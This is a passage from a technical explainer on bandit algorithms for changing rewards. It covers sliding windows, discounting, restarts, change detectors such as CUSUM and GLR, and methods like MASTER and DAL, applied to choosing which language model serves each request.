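The UCB versions never leave B with only five results, but they do this by sending it much of the traffic. With $\tau = 100$ and $\xi = 1/2$, sliding-window UCB gives a bonus of 0.68 to a model with five results and 0.16 to one with 95, so it immediately sends requests to B. The shares settle where the two indices are about equal. If A averages 90% and B averages 85%, B gets about 39% of the traffic indefinitely, which adds about two errors per hundred requests. Discounted UCB has a bonus twice as large and gives B about 44%. A window of 10,000 requests would reduce B's share under sliding-window UCB to about 9%, but A's old successes would then affect its average for 10,000 requests after a change.

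Whether the window counts requests or results also matters. Suppose a stricter judge lowers every model's score by 20 points. This is common drift, and A is still the better model. If the window covers the last 100 requests, both averages fall at about the same rate and A keeps its lead. If the rule keeps the last 100 results of each model, B's results span about 2,000 requests, because B gets only 5% of the traffic. A's average then falls quickly while B's still consists mostly of lenient scores, so the rule switches to B, the worse model. Garivier and Moulines avoid this problem by defining both of their rules by requests.

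### Choosing the length of the memory

For sliding-window UCB, Garivier and Moulines prove that the expected number of times the rule uses a model when a better one is available is at most

$$C\,\frac{T \ln \tau}{\tau} + \tau\,\Upsilon_T + \ln^2 \tau.$$

The first term is the price of relearning. There are about $T/\tau$ separate windows in $T$ requests, and in each one the rule needs a number of trials proportional to $\ln \tau$ to establish again that the model is inferior. The second term allows for up to $\tau$ wrong choices after each of the $\Upsilon_T$ change points, until the old results have left the window. A longer window shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The two are of similar size when

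$$\tau = 2\sqrt{\frac{T \ln T}{\Upsilon_T}},$$

and the number of wrong choices then grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\Upsilon_T\, T \ln T}$. The corresponding discount is $\gamma = 1 - \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{\Upsilon_T/T}$, and its guarantee is slightly weaker. For 100,000 requests and four change points, the window comes to about 1,070 requests and the discount to 0.998.

Both settings require the operator to know how many changes will occur. If changes keep arriving at a constant rate, the best window stops growing with $T$ and the losses grow in proportion to the number of requests. Rules with a fixed memory can't avoid this, though the loss per request is lower when changes are less frequent.

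The guarantee is also weak for models of similar quality. The factor $C$ contains $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the model and the best one when the model is inferior. At a gap of five points, the formula permits at least $800 \ln \tau$ trials of the worse model per window. This is more than the whole window unless $\tau$ exceeds about 7,100 requests. With four changes, the recommended window is that long only if the organisation expects more than three million requests. At smaller volumes, the proof doesn't rule out using the worse model all the time.

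In simulations, both rules did well on larger gaps. Garivier and Moulines set up three options with success rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, and raised the third to 0.9 between the 3,000th and the 5,000th of 10,000 rounds. UCB1 reacted quickly to the rise, since it had tried the third option only a few times and its bonus was still large. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to the first option because the third had a long record of success. The two forgetting rules handled both changes about equally well. They also followed an option whose success rate rose and fell smoothly, while UCB1 did not. Garivier and Moulines set the memory using the true length of the run and number of changes, so an operator who has to guess these should expect somewhat worse results.

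The simulation described earlier, built from real clicks on 80 promoted items, would be a much harder test. With a discount of 0.99, the memory holds little more than one result per item, and discounted UCB's bonus of about 2.7 is far larger than any difference in click rates, so the rule would work through the items in turn. Telling a click rate of 1% from one of 0.5% by two standard errors would take about 2,400 results per item, or a window of some 190,000 requests. A team with three language models that are right most of the time is in a far better position, and results on click logs may understate how well forgetting would work there.

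### Scheduled restarts and the best possible rate

Garivier and Moulines's result about rules with logarithmic regret, which can lose almost in proportion to $T$ after a change, follows from a more general trade-off. If $R_0$ is a rule's regret when rewards are fixed and $R_1$ is its dynamic regret when a normally inferior model becomes the best for a while, then under mild conditions

$$R_1 \ge \frac{c\,T}{R_0},$$

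where $c$ depends on the reward distributions. Halving the losses in quiet times doubles this lower limit on the losses after a change. The larger of the two can't be smaller than order $\sqrt{T}$, whatever the rule.

That result concerns a small number of jumps. Besbes and colleagues allow any pattern of movement within the variation budget $V_T$, including many small shifts, and the best achievable rate is then worse. They prove that the worst-case dynamic regret of any rule is at least of order

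$$(K V_T)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}.$$

The exponents come from balancing sampling error against staleness. Suppose a rule starts afresh every $B$ requests. Within each batch, a model gets about $B/K$ results, which leaves an error of order $\sqrt{K/B}$ in its average. Choosing on the basis of such averages can cost that much per request, or $T\sqrt{K/B}$ in total. Meanwhile, the expected rewards may move during a batch. Each unit of movement can mislead the rule for up to $B$ requests, so staleness costs up to about $B V_T$. Short batches make the first cost large and long batches the second. The two are equal when

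$$B = K^{1/3}\left(\frac{T}{V_T}\right)^{2/3},$$

and putting this value into $B V_T$ gives $(K V_T)^{1/3} T^{2/3}$.

To prove that no cleverer rule can avoid this, Besbes and colleagues construct a similar hard case. At the start of each batch, one model, chosen at random, becomes better than the rest by about $\sqrt{K/B}$. This margin is too small for any rule to find the better model reliably before the batch ends, and nothing learned in one batch helps in the next.

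Their own rule, Rexp3, attains this rate apart from a factor that depends on the logarithm of $K$. It repeatedly restarts an older rule called Exp3:

1. At the start of a batch, give every model a weight $w_k = 1$.
2. For each request, pick model $k$ with probability $p_k = (1-\eta)\,w_k / \sum_j w_j + \eta/K$, where $\eta$ sets a minimum amount of exploration.
3. Divide the reward by $p_k$, and multiply the chosen model's weight by $\exp(\eta\, r / (K p_k))$.
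4. After $B$ requests, discard all the weights and return to the first step.

The probability $p_k$ is the model's propensity. Dividing by it gives each result from a rarely used model more weight, which compensates for having fewer of them. With two models, 100,000 requests and a budget of 1 (enough for five drops of 20 points), Rexp3 restarts about every 2,400 requests.

Besbes and colleagues measured how fast regret grew in 20,000 simulated runs at each setting. With a fixed budget, regret grew roughly as $T^{0.70}$, close to the predicted exponent of two-thirds. When the budget itself grew as $\sqrt{T}$, regret was still growing faster than predicted at horizons of up to 40,000 requests, with a measured exponent of 0.92 rather than 0.83.

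The schedule depends on $V_T$, which an operator is unlikely to know. If rewards move eight times as much as expected, the batches should have been a quarter as long. Past traffic is only a partial guide, since it shows how rewards moved for the models in use and very little about the others. $V_T$ also includes drift common to all the models, such as that caused by changes in the judge, so an operator who allows for all of it will restart more often than the choice between models requires.

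### Belief inertia

Many proofs about changing rewards rely on rarely used models, whose improvement goes undetected because the rule does not test them. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, show that old averages can do as much damage, an effect they call belief inertia. This effect kept model A in use after its accuracy fell.

Mendelson and Tadmor's example for epsilon-greedy resembles models A and B. One option always gives a reward of 0.5, while the other gives 0 for the first half of the period and 1 for the second half. The rule tries the second option at a steady rate, so it observes the improvement. But that option's overall average reaches 0.5 only when its new successes are as numerous as its old failures, which at the same rate of exploration takes about as long as the first half did. A different example covers very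 small $\varepsilon$. They conclude that for every constant $\varepsilon$ there is a case with a single change in which the rule loses at least $T/8$.

It is harder to make UCB1 settle on the wrong model, because its bonus favours models with short records. In one construction, every model gives a reward of 0 until UCB1 has tried each one many times and the bonuses are small. One model then starts to give a reward of 1, and the others give a moderate reward. If UCB1 picks one of the others first, that model's average rises faster than its bonus shrinks. Its index stays highest, and UCB1 never tries the best model again.

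No real model fails on every request, but faulty scoring could cause the same problem. Suppose a broken judge marks the first 50 answers of each of two models as wrong and then recovers. UCB1 will tend to stay with whichever model first gets credit for a correct answer. The other model has an average of zero and a bonus that stays below 0.68 for the first 100,000 requests. If the favoured model is right 85% of the time, its average soon exceeds 0.68, and UCB1 keeps choosing it even if the other would now be right 95% of the time. If somebody noticed the faulty scores, deleting them would solve the problem.

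The 2025 version of the paper also shows that a rule that restarts periodically, $d$ times in all, loses at least $\tfrac{1}{20}\sqrt{KdT}$ in some case where nothing changes. This lower limit is $\sqrt{d}$ times the one for a rule that never restarts. Restarting every 2,400 requests, as in the example above, raises the limit by a factor of about 6.5 over 100,000 requests. Mendelson and Tadmor also state that restarts don't prevent losses proportional to $T$ for epsilon-greedy or UCB1, which seems to contradict what Besbes and colleagues proved for scheduled restarts.

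The two results are consistent if the number of restarts, $d$, can vary. When there is one change, the loss that Mendelson and Tadmor derive from inertia is proportional to $T/d$, so it grows in proportion to $T$ if $d$ is fixed. If $d$ grows as $T^{1/3}$, the losses from inertia and from restarting both grow as $T^{2/3}$, the same rate as Rexp3's. A service with more traffic therefore needs more restarts in the same period, and ten a year may be enough for a small service but far too few for a large one.

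A later revision of the paper leaves out the restart theorems and turns to sliding-window UCB. It proves that for every window length, some case with at most one change costs the rule at least

$$\tfrac{1}{20}\,(K \ln T)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}.$$

A long window risks the trap just described, while a short one keeps sending traffic to models that are only slightly worse. Garivier and Moulines obtained a regret bound close to $\sqrt{T}$ because they held the gap between models fixed as $T$ grew. Mendelson and Tadmor let the gap shrink, and worst-case regret then grows at least as fast as $T^{3/4}$ with the window that Garivier and Moulines recommend for a fixed number of changes. The $T^{3/4}$ result is probably more relevant here, because models competing for the same job are often close in quality.

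### Information that expires

Discounts, windows and restarts are all meant to improve the estimate of how good each model is now. Liu and colleagues argue that better estimates solve only part of the problem. Exploring a model gives up reward now to make better choices later, and the benefit is small if the information will soon be out of date.

They illustrate this with two coins that pay a dollar for heads. The first is known to land heads 99% of the time. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails, and after each toss there is a 99% chance that it is replaced with a new coin from the bag. One toss shows which kind of coin the second one is, but that information is almost always useless by the next toss. The right policy is to keep tossing the first coin, which pays an average of 99 cents per toss.

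Thompson sampling doesn't do this, even with full knowledge of how the game works. At each toss, it draws a value for the second coin, and at least 49.5% of the time this value is 1, which is higher than 0.99. It therefore tosses the second coin about half the time and earns at most 75 cents per toss. With enough such coins, only 1% of which are good, it earns at most two cents per toss. The versions that discount old results or use a window have the same flaw and can make it worse, because their distributions for unused models widen, which leads to more exploration.

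If a new coin replaced the second one before every toss, it would no longer be clear that anything in the game was changing. The hidden bias would jump constantly, so $\Upsilon_T$ would be very large. Yet a player would see results just like those of a single fair coin. In *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023), the same three authors argue that if two bandits offer indistinguishable experiences, both should count as stationary or neither should. Let $R_{t,a}$ be the reward that option $a$ would give at time $t$. A bandit is stationary by their definition if, for every sequence of options $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and any two sets of distinct times,

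$$(R_{t_1,a_1}, \dots, R_{t_n,a_n}) \quad \text{and} \quad (R_{t'_1,a_1}, \dots, R_{t'_n,a_n})$$

have the same joint distribution. The results may depend on which options the player chooses, but not on when.

Suppose a deployed model receives easy and hard requests in random order, and gets the easy ones right and the hard ones wrong. If difficulty is treated as part of the model's state, its expected reward jumps repeatedly between 1 and 0. Unless the rule can identify hard requests in advance, it cannot track these jumps, and a shorter memory would only add noise. Dynamic regret measured against the jumps would penalise the rule for failing to predict the random order of requests.

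Predictive sampling, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, changes what Thompson sampling draws. For each request:

1. Draw a plausible sequence of all future rewards, given the results so far.
2. Treat that sequence as true, and work out what it implies about each model's expected reward now.
3. Use the model with the highest expected reward.

Predictive sampling explores a model that changes slowly, because the model's future rewards are good evidence of its present quality, which makes the estimates in the second step vary widely from one draw to the next. The estimates barely vary for a model that changes fast, since its future rewards are weak evidence of its present quality. For the second coin, they always lie between about 0.25 and 0.76, so predictive sampling never tosses it. When rewards don't change at all, the method makes the same choices as Thompson sampling.

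The effect is easiest to quantify when each model's expected reward wanders around a long-run mean and keeps a fraction $\phi$ of its deviation from one request to the next. Predictive sampling then draws from a distribution with the same mean as Thompson sampling's, but with the variance multiplied by

$$\frac{\phi^2 s^2}{\phi^2 s^2 + x},$$

where $s^2$ is the current uncertainty about the model's expected reward and $x$ is a constant set by the drift and the noise. In one of the paper's experiments, a fast-changing option had $\phi = 0.1$ and a slow one had $\phi = 0.99$. For options without recent results, these values give factors of less than 1% and about 90%.

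Predictive sampling collected more reward in that experiment than discounted UCB, sliding-window UCB, Rexp3 and ordinary Thompson sampling, but the comparison favoured it. Liu and colleagues gave it the true parameters of the drift. They set the memories of the two UCB rules with Garivier and Moulines's formulas, which are for a known number of change points, although the expected rewards in the experiment changed at every step. Taken literally, the formulas then give a window of five or six requests and a discount factor of 0.75. Both make the memory far too short to learn much. A fairer test would choose each rule's memory by trial on similar data.

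The formal guarantees are also limited. In a two-coin game where the first coin lands heads 90% of the time, the chance of replacement must exceed 85% per toss before the paper's bounds prove that predictive sampling beats Thompson sampling. Liu and colleagues note that if an option's reward has no noise and changes at regular intervals, predictive sampling hardly responds to how long information lasts.

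The main practical obstacle to predictive sampling is that it needs a model of the drift. Public records can supply part of one. The name deepseek-chat covered ten documented releases in nineteen months, which suggests an update about every two months. A model that the team hosts itself changes only when the team changes it, so a test of that model should stay informative for longer if the requests and the scoring hold steady. But release dates don't show how much an update will change accuracy on a particular job, so a team would have to estimate that from its own results before and after earlier updates.

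## Detecting a change and starting again

Discounts and windows discard old results at the same pace whether or not anything has changed. The alternative is to keep every result until a statistical test indicates that a model's performance has changed, then delete the results and start again. Results accumulate between detected changes, so a weaker model needs less and less traffic. By contrast, sliding-window UCB with a window of 100 requests kept giving model B 39% of the traffic indefinitely.

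The classic test is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total of the evidence that a success rate has moved from an old value to a new one. Each result adds the logarithm of a ratio, its probability under the new rate divided by its probability under the old one. The total never drops below zero, and the test signals a change when the total reaches a threshold.

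Model A's accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. A wrong answer adds $\ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10$ to the total, and a right answer subtracts 0.25. Before the fall, the total drifts downwards and stays near zero. Afterwards, it rises by an average of 0.154 per result, so it reaches a threshold of $\ln 1000$, or 6.9, after about 45 results. A makes about seven extra errors in that time, compared with 48 under overall averages and four with a window of 100.

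This threshold guarantees an average of at least 1,000 results between false alarms. The case for detection is that a slightly longer delay makes false alarms much rarer. Raising the threshold to $\ln 100{,}000$ makes that guaranteed average a hundred times longer but lengthens the delay after a change only to about 75 results.

### A bandit with an alarm on each model

A team seldom knows the old success rate exactly, and it can't know the new one in advance. Liu, Lee and Shroff (2017), in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, adapted CUSUM to this situation and combined it with UCB. Their rule, CUSUM-UCB, runs a separate detector for each model. For each request:

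1. With probability $\alpha$, pick one of the $K$ models at random. Otherwise, use the model with the highest UCB index, counting only results since that model's last restart.
2. If the chosen model has fewer than $M$ results since its restart, use the new one to build its baseline average, $\hat{u}$.
3. If the baseline is complete, use the new result $y$ to update two sums, one for improvement and one for decline:

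$$g^+ \leftarrow \max(0,\; g^+ + y - \hat{u} - \epsilon), \qquad g^- \leftarrow \max(0,\; g^- + \hat{u} - y - \epsilon).$$

4. If either sum reaches the threshold $h$, delete this model's record and start a new baseline.

The first step, forced exploration, supplies the detectors with results on models that UCB would rarely choose. The slack $\epsilon$ holds both sums near zero while nothing changes, and the proofs require every change to be at least $3\epsilon$. Catching changes of ten percentage points therefore requires a slack of at most 3.3 points. With that slack, if a model improves from 80% to 90%, its upper sum rises by about 0.067 per result. With $h$ at about 15, which gives roughly the same protection against false alarms as $\ln 1000$ did above, detection takes up to about 240 results.

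The baseline is a bigger problem, because if it is off by more than $\epsilon$, one of the sums drifts upwards and eventually causes a false alarm. For a model that is right 80% of the time, estimating the baseline to within 3.3 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 550 results. If the model receives 1% of the traffic, the detector can start only after about 55,000 requests.

The generalised likelihood-ratio test avoids a fixed baseline. It tries every way of splitting a model's record into an earlier and a later part, and measures how much better two separate averages fit than a single one. Write $\hat{\mu}_{a:b}$ for the average of results $a$ to $b$, and

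$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\,\big[\ln p - \ln q\big] + (1-p)\,\big[\ln(1-p) - \ln(1-q)\big]$$

for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two success rates. After $n$ results, the test raises an alarm if, for some split $s$,

$$s\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat{\mu}_{1:s}, \hat{\mu}_{1:n}) + (n-s)\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat{\mu}_{s+1:n}, \hat{\mu}_{1:n}) \;\ge\; \ln\frac{n^{3/2}}{\delta}.$$

The right-hand side is one of the thresholds used in practice, often with $\delta = 1/\sqrt{T}$. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, combined this test with klUCB, a version of UCB that builds its bonus from the same divergence. The resulting rule, GLR-klUCB, does not need to know the success rates in advance. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Piecewise-Stationary Cascading Bandits* (2019) reports that the likelihood-ratio test also detects changes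 sooner on average than CUSUM. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018) instead compares the averages in the two halves of a sliding window, arguing that a simple detector may be enough.

Detecting a change takes more results when the rates are unknown. With a million requests, $\delta$ is 1/1000, so the threshold is $\ln 1000$ plus $1.5 \ln n$ to account for searching all the splits. If a model improves from 80% to 90% after 1,000 results, the test needs roughly 850 more to raise an alarm, compared with about 188 for a CUSUM test given both rates in advance.

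Liu, Lee and Shroff bound how often their rule uses a worse model. With $F$ for the expected number of false alarms and $D$ for the expected delay, the bound is, apart from a small constant,

$$(\Upsilon_T + F)\left(\frac{4 \ln T}{\Delta^2} + \frac{\pi^2}{3}\right) + \Upsilon_T D + \frac{\alpha T}{K}.$$

The first term covers relearning after every alarm, true or false. With a gap of five points and 100,000 requests, it allows about 18,400 uses of the worse model per restart, so the guarantee is of very little use for models this close. The other terms cover the delays and the forced exploration. Choosing $h$ and $\alpha$ to keep the total small requires knowing the number of changes, as does choosing the length of a window.

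In a simulation built from clicks on five Yahoo! news articles, the regret of discounted UCB, sliding-window UCB and Rexp3 grew in proportion to $T$, while that of CUSUM-UCB grew roughly as $T^{0.69}$. With 100 articles, the exponent for CUSUM-UCB was 0.85. Both results make the detector look somewhat better than it is, because Liu, Lee and Shroff set each article's true click rate to its average over successive blocks of 5,000 time steps, which made the rates change in jumps, and chose $\epsilon$ and $M$ using prior knowledge of the data.

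### Restarting one record or all of them

CUSUM-UCB deletes only the record of the model whose alarm went off. This works well when a single model is updated, since the results on its rivals are still valid, but badly when the judge changes. If a stricter judge takes A from 90% to 70% and B from 85% to 65%, A's alarm goes off first, because A gets most of the traffic. The rule then switches to B, whose recorded scores are still the old, lenient ones. The same mistake occurs with a window that keeps each model's last 100 results. If B's record holds 50 old results, its average takes about 150 new ones to fall below 70%. B's own alarm should go off sooner, because B is now getting the traffic. A CUSUM test tuned to a drop of that size would need about 57 results to detect it, and using B in the meantime would cause about three extra errors.

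Restarting every record at any alarm avoids the mismatch, but throws away good results whenever only one model has changed. It also makes false alarms more harmful, since each one erases the results for the whole pool. A team that has the judge re-score a fixed set of human-marked answers, as in Li's method, can restart every record if the judge's scoring has changed and only one record if it has not.

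### The improvement nobody sees

A decline in the leading model is the easy case, because that model supplies plenty of results. An improvement in a model that is hardly used is far harder to detect. Let the leader stay at 85%, and let B improve from 80% to 90%. Even if CUSUM knows both of B's rates, each result adds only

$$\mathrm{kl}(0.9,\, 0.8) = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.037$$

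to the total on average. A threshold of $\ln 1000$ therefore takes about $6.9/0.037$, or 188, results. If B gets 1% of the traffic, that is about 18,800 requests. The opposite change in a leader with 99% of the traffic, from 90% to 80%, would take about 160 requests.

A larger share for B shortens the delay, but until B improves, every request it gets is five points more likely to go wrong.

| B's share of traffic | Requests until the alarm | Extra errors from testing B, per 100,000 requests, while it is worse | Extra errors from not using B, once it is better |
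|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18,800 | 50 | 930 |
| 4% | 4,700 | 200 | 226 |
| 10% | 1,880 | 500 | 85 |

If B improves once in $T$ requests, the two kinds of error roughly balance at a share of $\sqrt{188/T}$. This is 4.3% for 100,000 requests and 1.4% for a million, with total losses of about 430 and 1,370 errors. Even with the best share, ten times the traffic means about three times the loss. A team that expects several such improvements should test more, and one that expects none should hardly test at all, but few teams know which case applies to them.

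*A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) proposes diminishing exploration, in which forced tests are frequent after a restart and become rarer until the next alarm. The schedule can be set without knowing the number of changes, but a model's improvement will take longest to detect if it happens long after the last alarm.

### Methods that need no forecast of change

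Several algorithms are designed to do nearly as well as if they had been given the amount of change in advance. AdSwitch, which Auer and colleagues published in 2019, sets aside options that look worse and retests them in random bursts. Short bursts, which can reveal a large improvement, are more frequent than the long bursts needed to reveal a small one. If a burst reveals a change, the algorithm starts again.

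AdSwitch's guarantee weakens with every change in the rewards, including changes that don't affect the choice. Later work counts only the changes that do. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) compares two such algorithms, META and ArmSwitch. ArmSwitch adapts to the number of times the best option changes. META, by Suk and Kpotufe, adapts to the number of significant shifts, which is never larger. A significant shift happens when no option has remained safe to use since the previous shift. An option stops being safe once, over some stretch of $n$ requests, using it would have lost at least $\sqrt{Kn}$ in reward compared with the best option at each moment, where $K$ is the number of options. With two models, one that trails by five percentage points reaches this limit after 800 requests.

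With $S$ significant shifts, META's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{K(S+1)T}$, up to logarithmic factors. Counting only significant shifts suits a team that only wants to choose a model. Drift shared by all the models, such as a stricter judge causes, doesn't add to $S$, and neither does an update that lowers the leader from 90% to 87% while its rival is at 85%.

MASTER, which Wei and Luo published in 2021, is more general because it can adapt almost any bandit algorithm designed for fixed rewards to changing ones. It runs copies of the algorithm over randomly scheduled periods of different lengths, and each copy gives an optimistic estimate of the best reward available. MASTER then uses two tests to detect change. The first raises an alarm if a copy's average reward is far above an earlier estimate, which suggests that something has improved. The second raises an alarm if rewards fall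 far short of the estimates, suggesting that something has got worse.

"Far" turns out to be very far. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, examined the thresholds with all their constants. The lower of the two is at least

$$\frac{18\,(\log_2 T + 1)\,\ln T}{\sqrt{T}},$$

and the other is three times as high. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither test can ever measure a difference greater than 1. For 100,000 requests, the lower threshold is at least 11.5. Gerogiannis and colleagues conclude that MASTER's detector is ineffective for horizons up to at least 1.24 billion steps. With the settings that Wei and Luo propose for two options, the figure is 143 billion.

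In the best case, both tests could work after 1.24 billion requests. By the same formula, the test for decline could in principle go off from about 80 million. The difference hardly matters to a team with a handful of models and ordinary traffic, but a very large service might pass 80 million. MASTER's guarantee takes even longer to become useful. Gerogiannis and colleagues show that its bound on regret exceeds $T$, the most that any rule could lose, until $T$ reaches about $4 \times 10^{14}$.

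Another test ran MASTER on five options over 100,000 steps, with between about 10 and 3,000 changes and 4,000 runs at each setting. MASTER never declared a change, and its regret was close to that of a rule that restarts at random about once every 20 steps. GLR-klUCB declared an average of 8.3 changes when there were 10, each of which moved a random selection of the options by 10 to 40 points.

The same experiments show that detecting changes remains hard. In a second set-up, the worst option became the best, leading the rest by between half a point and five points. This is much closer to the case of competing models of similar quality, and GLR-klUCB declared on average only 1.2 changes out of 10. In the easier set-up, versions with the same test but no forced exploration had lower regret than GLR-klUCB, so forced exploration added more regret there than it saved.

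*DARLING* (2026), by the same three researchers, reports an error in MASTER's regret analysis that they believe cannot be fixed. The error leaves the guarantee unproven, though it may still be true. The researchers are developing a rival method, but anyone can check the size of the thresholds with simple arithmetic.

### Detection-augmented learning

The rival method is Detection Augmented Learning (DAL). *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds it from a bandit algorithm for fixed rewards, a change detector and a schedule of forced tests, each of which can be swapped for an alternative. When the detector finds a change in any record, DAL deletes all the records and restarts the bandit algorithm.

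The detector can be the likelihood-ratio test or a close relative that adds up the evidence over all splits. Huang and Veeravalli (2025) analysed both in *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments*. The number of results each test needs before and after a change grows only with the logarithm of $T$. DAL doesn't require the number, size or timing of the changes as inputs, but its guarantee assumes that each change is visible in at least one record and that changes are far enough apart for the detector to collect enough results in between. Zhang makes the same point about this whole family of methods, which need no advance knowledge of the changes but do not have a guarantee for every pattern of drift.

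For a handful of models, the spacing assumption is severe. Without contexts, the published schedule sets the frequency of forced exploration after $k-1$ restarts to

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\sqrt{kK}}{2\sqrt{T}\,\ln^2 T},$$

and tests each model once every $K/\alpha_k$ requests. For two models and 100,000 requests, DAL would test each model at the start and come back to it about 119,000 requests later, after the period had ended. The guarantee applies only if the detector can fill its quota from such tests before the first change. If it needed 200 results per model, the total would have to exceed 100 billion requests. On this point the theory of DAL is little more practical than that of MASTER.

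The program that Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues ran differs from the one in the proof, because in most experiments it also passed the bandit's ordinary results to the detector. Over 50,000 steps in nine kinds of bandit problem, it had lower regret than its competitors, though by less when changes were frequent. On nine real datasets, including click logs and clinical-trial records, it did best or close to best. Each comparison used 15 runs, and none enforced the spacing that the proof requires. These results are therefore evidence for restarting when a detector goes off, but much weaker evidence for the schedule of forced tests.

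DAL also coped with slow drift, which the theorem's guarantee does not cover. At the slowest drift in one setting, a rule that discounts old results had 7.3 times DAL's regret. In two of the three settings, the discounting rule did better than DAL once the drift was fast. A detector can wait until slow drift has added up to a change large enough to justify a restart, but fast drift makes the recorded results misleading before the detector responds.

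Another experiment used only the results of forced tests, which were apparently run much more often. DAL detected an average of 5.1 out of 9.3 changes in 50,000 steps, with an average delay of 1,624 steps for those it detected. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues then let a second bandit choose which option to test, favouring options whose results already showed signs of a change. This raised the detections to 6.3 and cut the delay to 1,030 steps, but left regret almost unchanged. Over a million steps, however, it reduced regret by about 13%. A team could easily do something similar by running extra tests on any model whose recent results look unusual.

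### When all the models change together

Forced tests would be unnecessary if a change in one model always showed up in the others. Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, study such global changes, in which every option's expected reward moves by a comparable amount. Monitoring the model in use is then enough to detect the change.

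Their method, ADR-bandit, runs an ordinary bandit without interference. After each result, it splits the record since the last restart at every possible point, into parts $W_1$ and $W_2$, and restarts everything if some option's two averages differ by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2|W_1|}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2|W_2|}}.$$

With $\delta = 1/T^3$, false alarms are so rare that regret stays logarithmic when nothing changes. This is consistent with Garivier and Moulines's result on rules with logarithmic regret. Their result relies on an improvement in an option the rule isn't using, but a global change would also show up in the leader.

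This protection makes the detector slow. Suppose there are 100,000 requests in all, and the leader has 10,000 results when its accuracy drops by 20 points. The detector then needs about 690 more results to raise an alarm, many times more than a well-tuned CUSUM test needs.

In simulations with 100 options, ADR-bandit with Thompson sampling had lower regret than methods with forced exploration, both when nothing changed and when all the success rates reversed. Komiyama and colleagues also tested a local change, in which only the top ten options dropped to 50% and later recovered. ADR-bandit sometimes missed these changes, and its regret grew in proportion to time, but it was still lower than the other methods' when the run ended. A longer run would have favoured the other methods, because a missed change adds the same regret with each request.

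Changes in the judge or in users' requests may well be global, but if they amount to common drift, restarting does not lead to a better choice of model. ADR-bandit is most useful when a shared cause changes the models' ranking, such as a new kind of request that suits some models and not others. An update to one rented model is a local change, and ADR-bandit can miss it altogether if it improves a model that is not the leader.

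### What a missed change costs

Detectors will miss some changes, but most proofs assume that they don't. Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026) examine the consequences in *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*. One missed change can hide the next. Suppose a model gives 500 results at 90% accuracy and then 500 at 80%, and the detector misses the drop. The average over all 1,000 results is 85%. If the model's accuracy then moves to 85%, comparing the average before and after this second change shows no difference.

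Gafni and colleagues designed their algorithm, Anytime Tracking CUSUM, on the premise that some changes are not worth detecting. It compares the averages before and after every possible split in the data and restarts when the difference, in units of its expected noise, exceeds a threshold that rises slowly with the time since the last restart. They prove that missed changes do limited harm, because a change that stays below the threshold is either small or brief. With $S$ changes over $T$ steps, the total squared error of the estimated average is at most of order $(S+1)\ln T$, and no method can do much better in the worst case. On records of processor use at Amazon Web Services, the algorithm followed the average more closely than a sliding window or a discounted average.

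This helps a team watching the success rate of its leading model, because the team doesn't need to detect every small change. But detection can be slow. With right-or-wrong scores, 10,000 earlier results and a 5% error allowance, the method would need about 2,000 new results to detect a ten-point change. Squared error also gives little weight to small errors that can matter when choosing between similar models. An error of five points over 1,000 requests adds only 2.5 to the total, compared with 40 for an error of 20 points, yet five points may be the whole gap between two models. Finally, the method needs a result at every step, which a rarely used model doesn't supply.

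Less noisy scores would reduce the number of results a team needs, but the team would still have to collect some. Zhang separates these two sources of loss. If a single result revealed B's quality exactly, the best share of tests in the example above would fall from 4.3% to about 0.3% for 100,000 requests, and the total loss would fall from about 430 errors to about 32. The loss would still grow with the square root of the traffic, because the team would still have to test B to get that result. Graded marks, or several scored answers per test, can therefore greatly reduce exploration but never eliminate it.

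In general, let $Q$ be a cap on the sum, over all requests, of the largest variance in any model's reward. For a team that knows both $Q$ and the variation budget $V_T$, Zhang shows that the best possible worst-case regret is, within a logarithmic factor and never more than $T$,

$$K + \sqrt{KQ} + (K Q V_T T)^{1/3} + \sqrt{KT}\,\min\{V_T, \sqrt{V_T}\}.$$

When results have no noise, the second and third terms vanish, but the last term, which comes from monitoring, remains. A rule that isn't given the budget must do worse than this in some cases, by a factor of at least $(T/K)^{1/4}$ times a constant. The constant in the proof is 1/128, so this factor is guaranteed to exceed 1 only above about 268 million requests per model. For smaller services, the theorem does not show that the penalty is large.

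A small drift budget lets the team test fewer models. If no model's accuracy can move by more than three points in the coming month, a model that is now more than six points behind the leader can't overtake it, so the team can stop testing that model for the month. The team must also allow for error in the measured gap. A limit on drift is easier to justify for models the team hosts itself than for rented ones.

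## Fixed random assignment and shadow runs

A bandit with windows, discounts or detectors still uses past rewards to choose which model gets the next request, and therefore which model supplies the next result. An A/B test assigns requests to models at random with fixed probabilities. It keeps sending traffic to a model that looks worse, but every model gets the same mixture of easy and hard requests, busy and quiet days, and lenient and strict judges.

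### Confusing a model with the days it served

Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests on weekdays and 1,000 at weekends, when the questions are harder. Model A is right 90% of the time on weekdays and 70% at weekends. Model B manages 88% and 68%, so A is two points better throughout. If A gets 20% of the weekday traffic and 80% of the weekend traffic, the records look like this:

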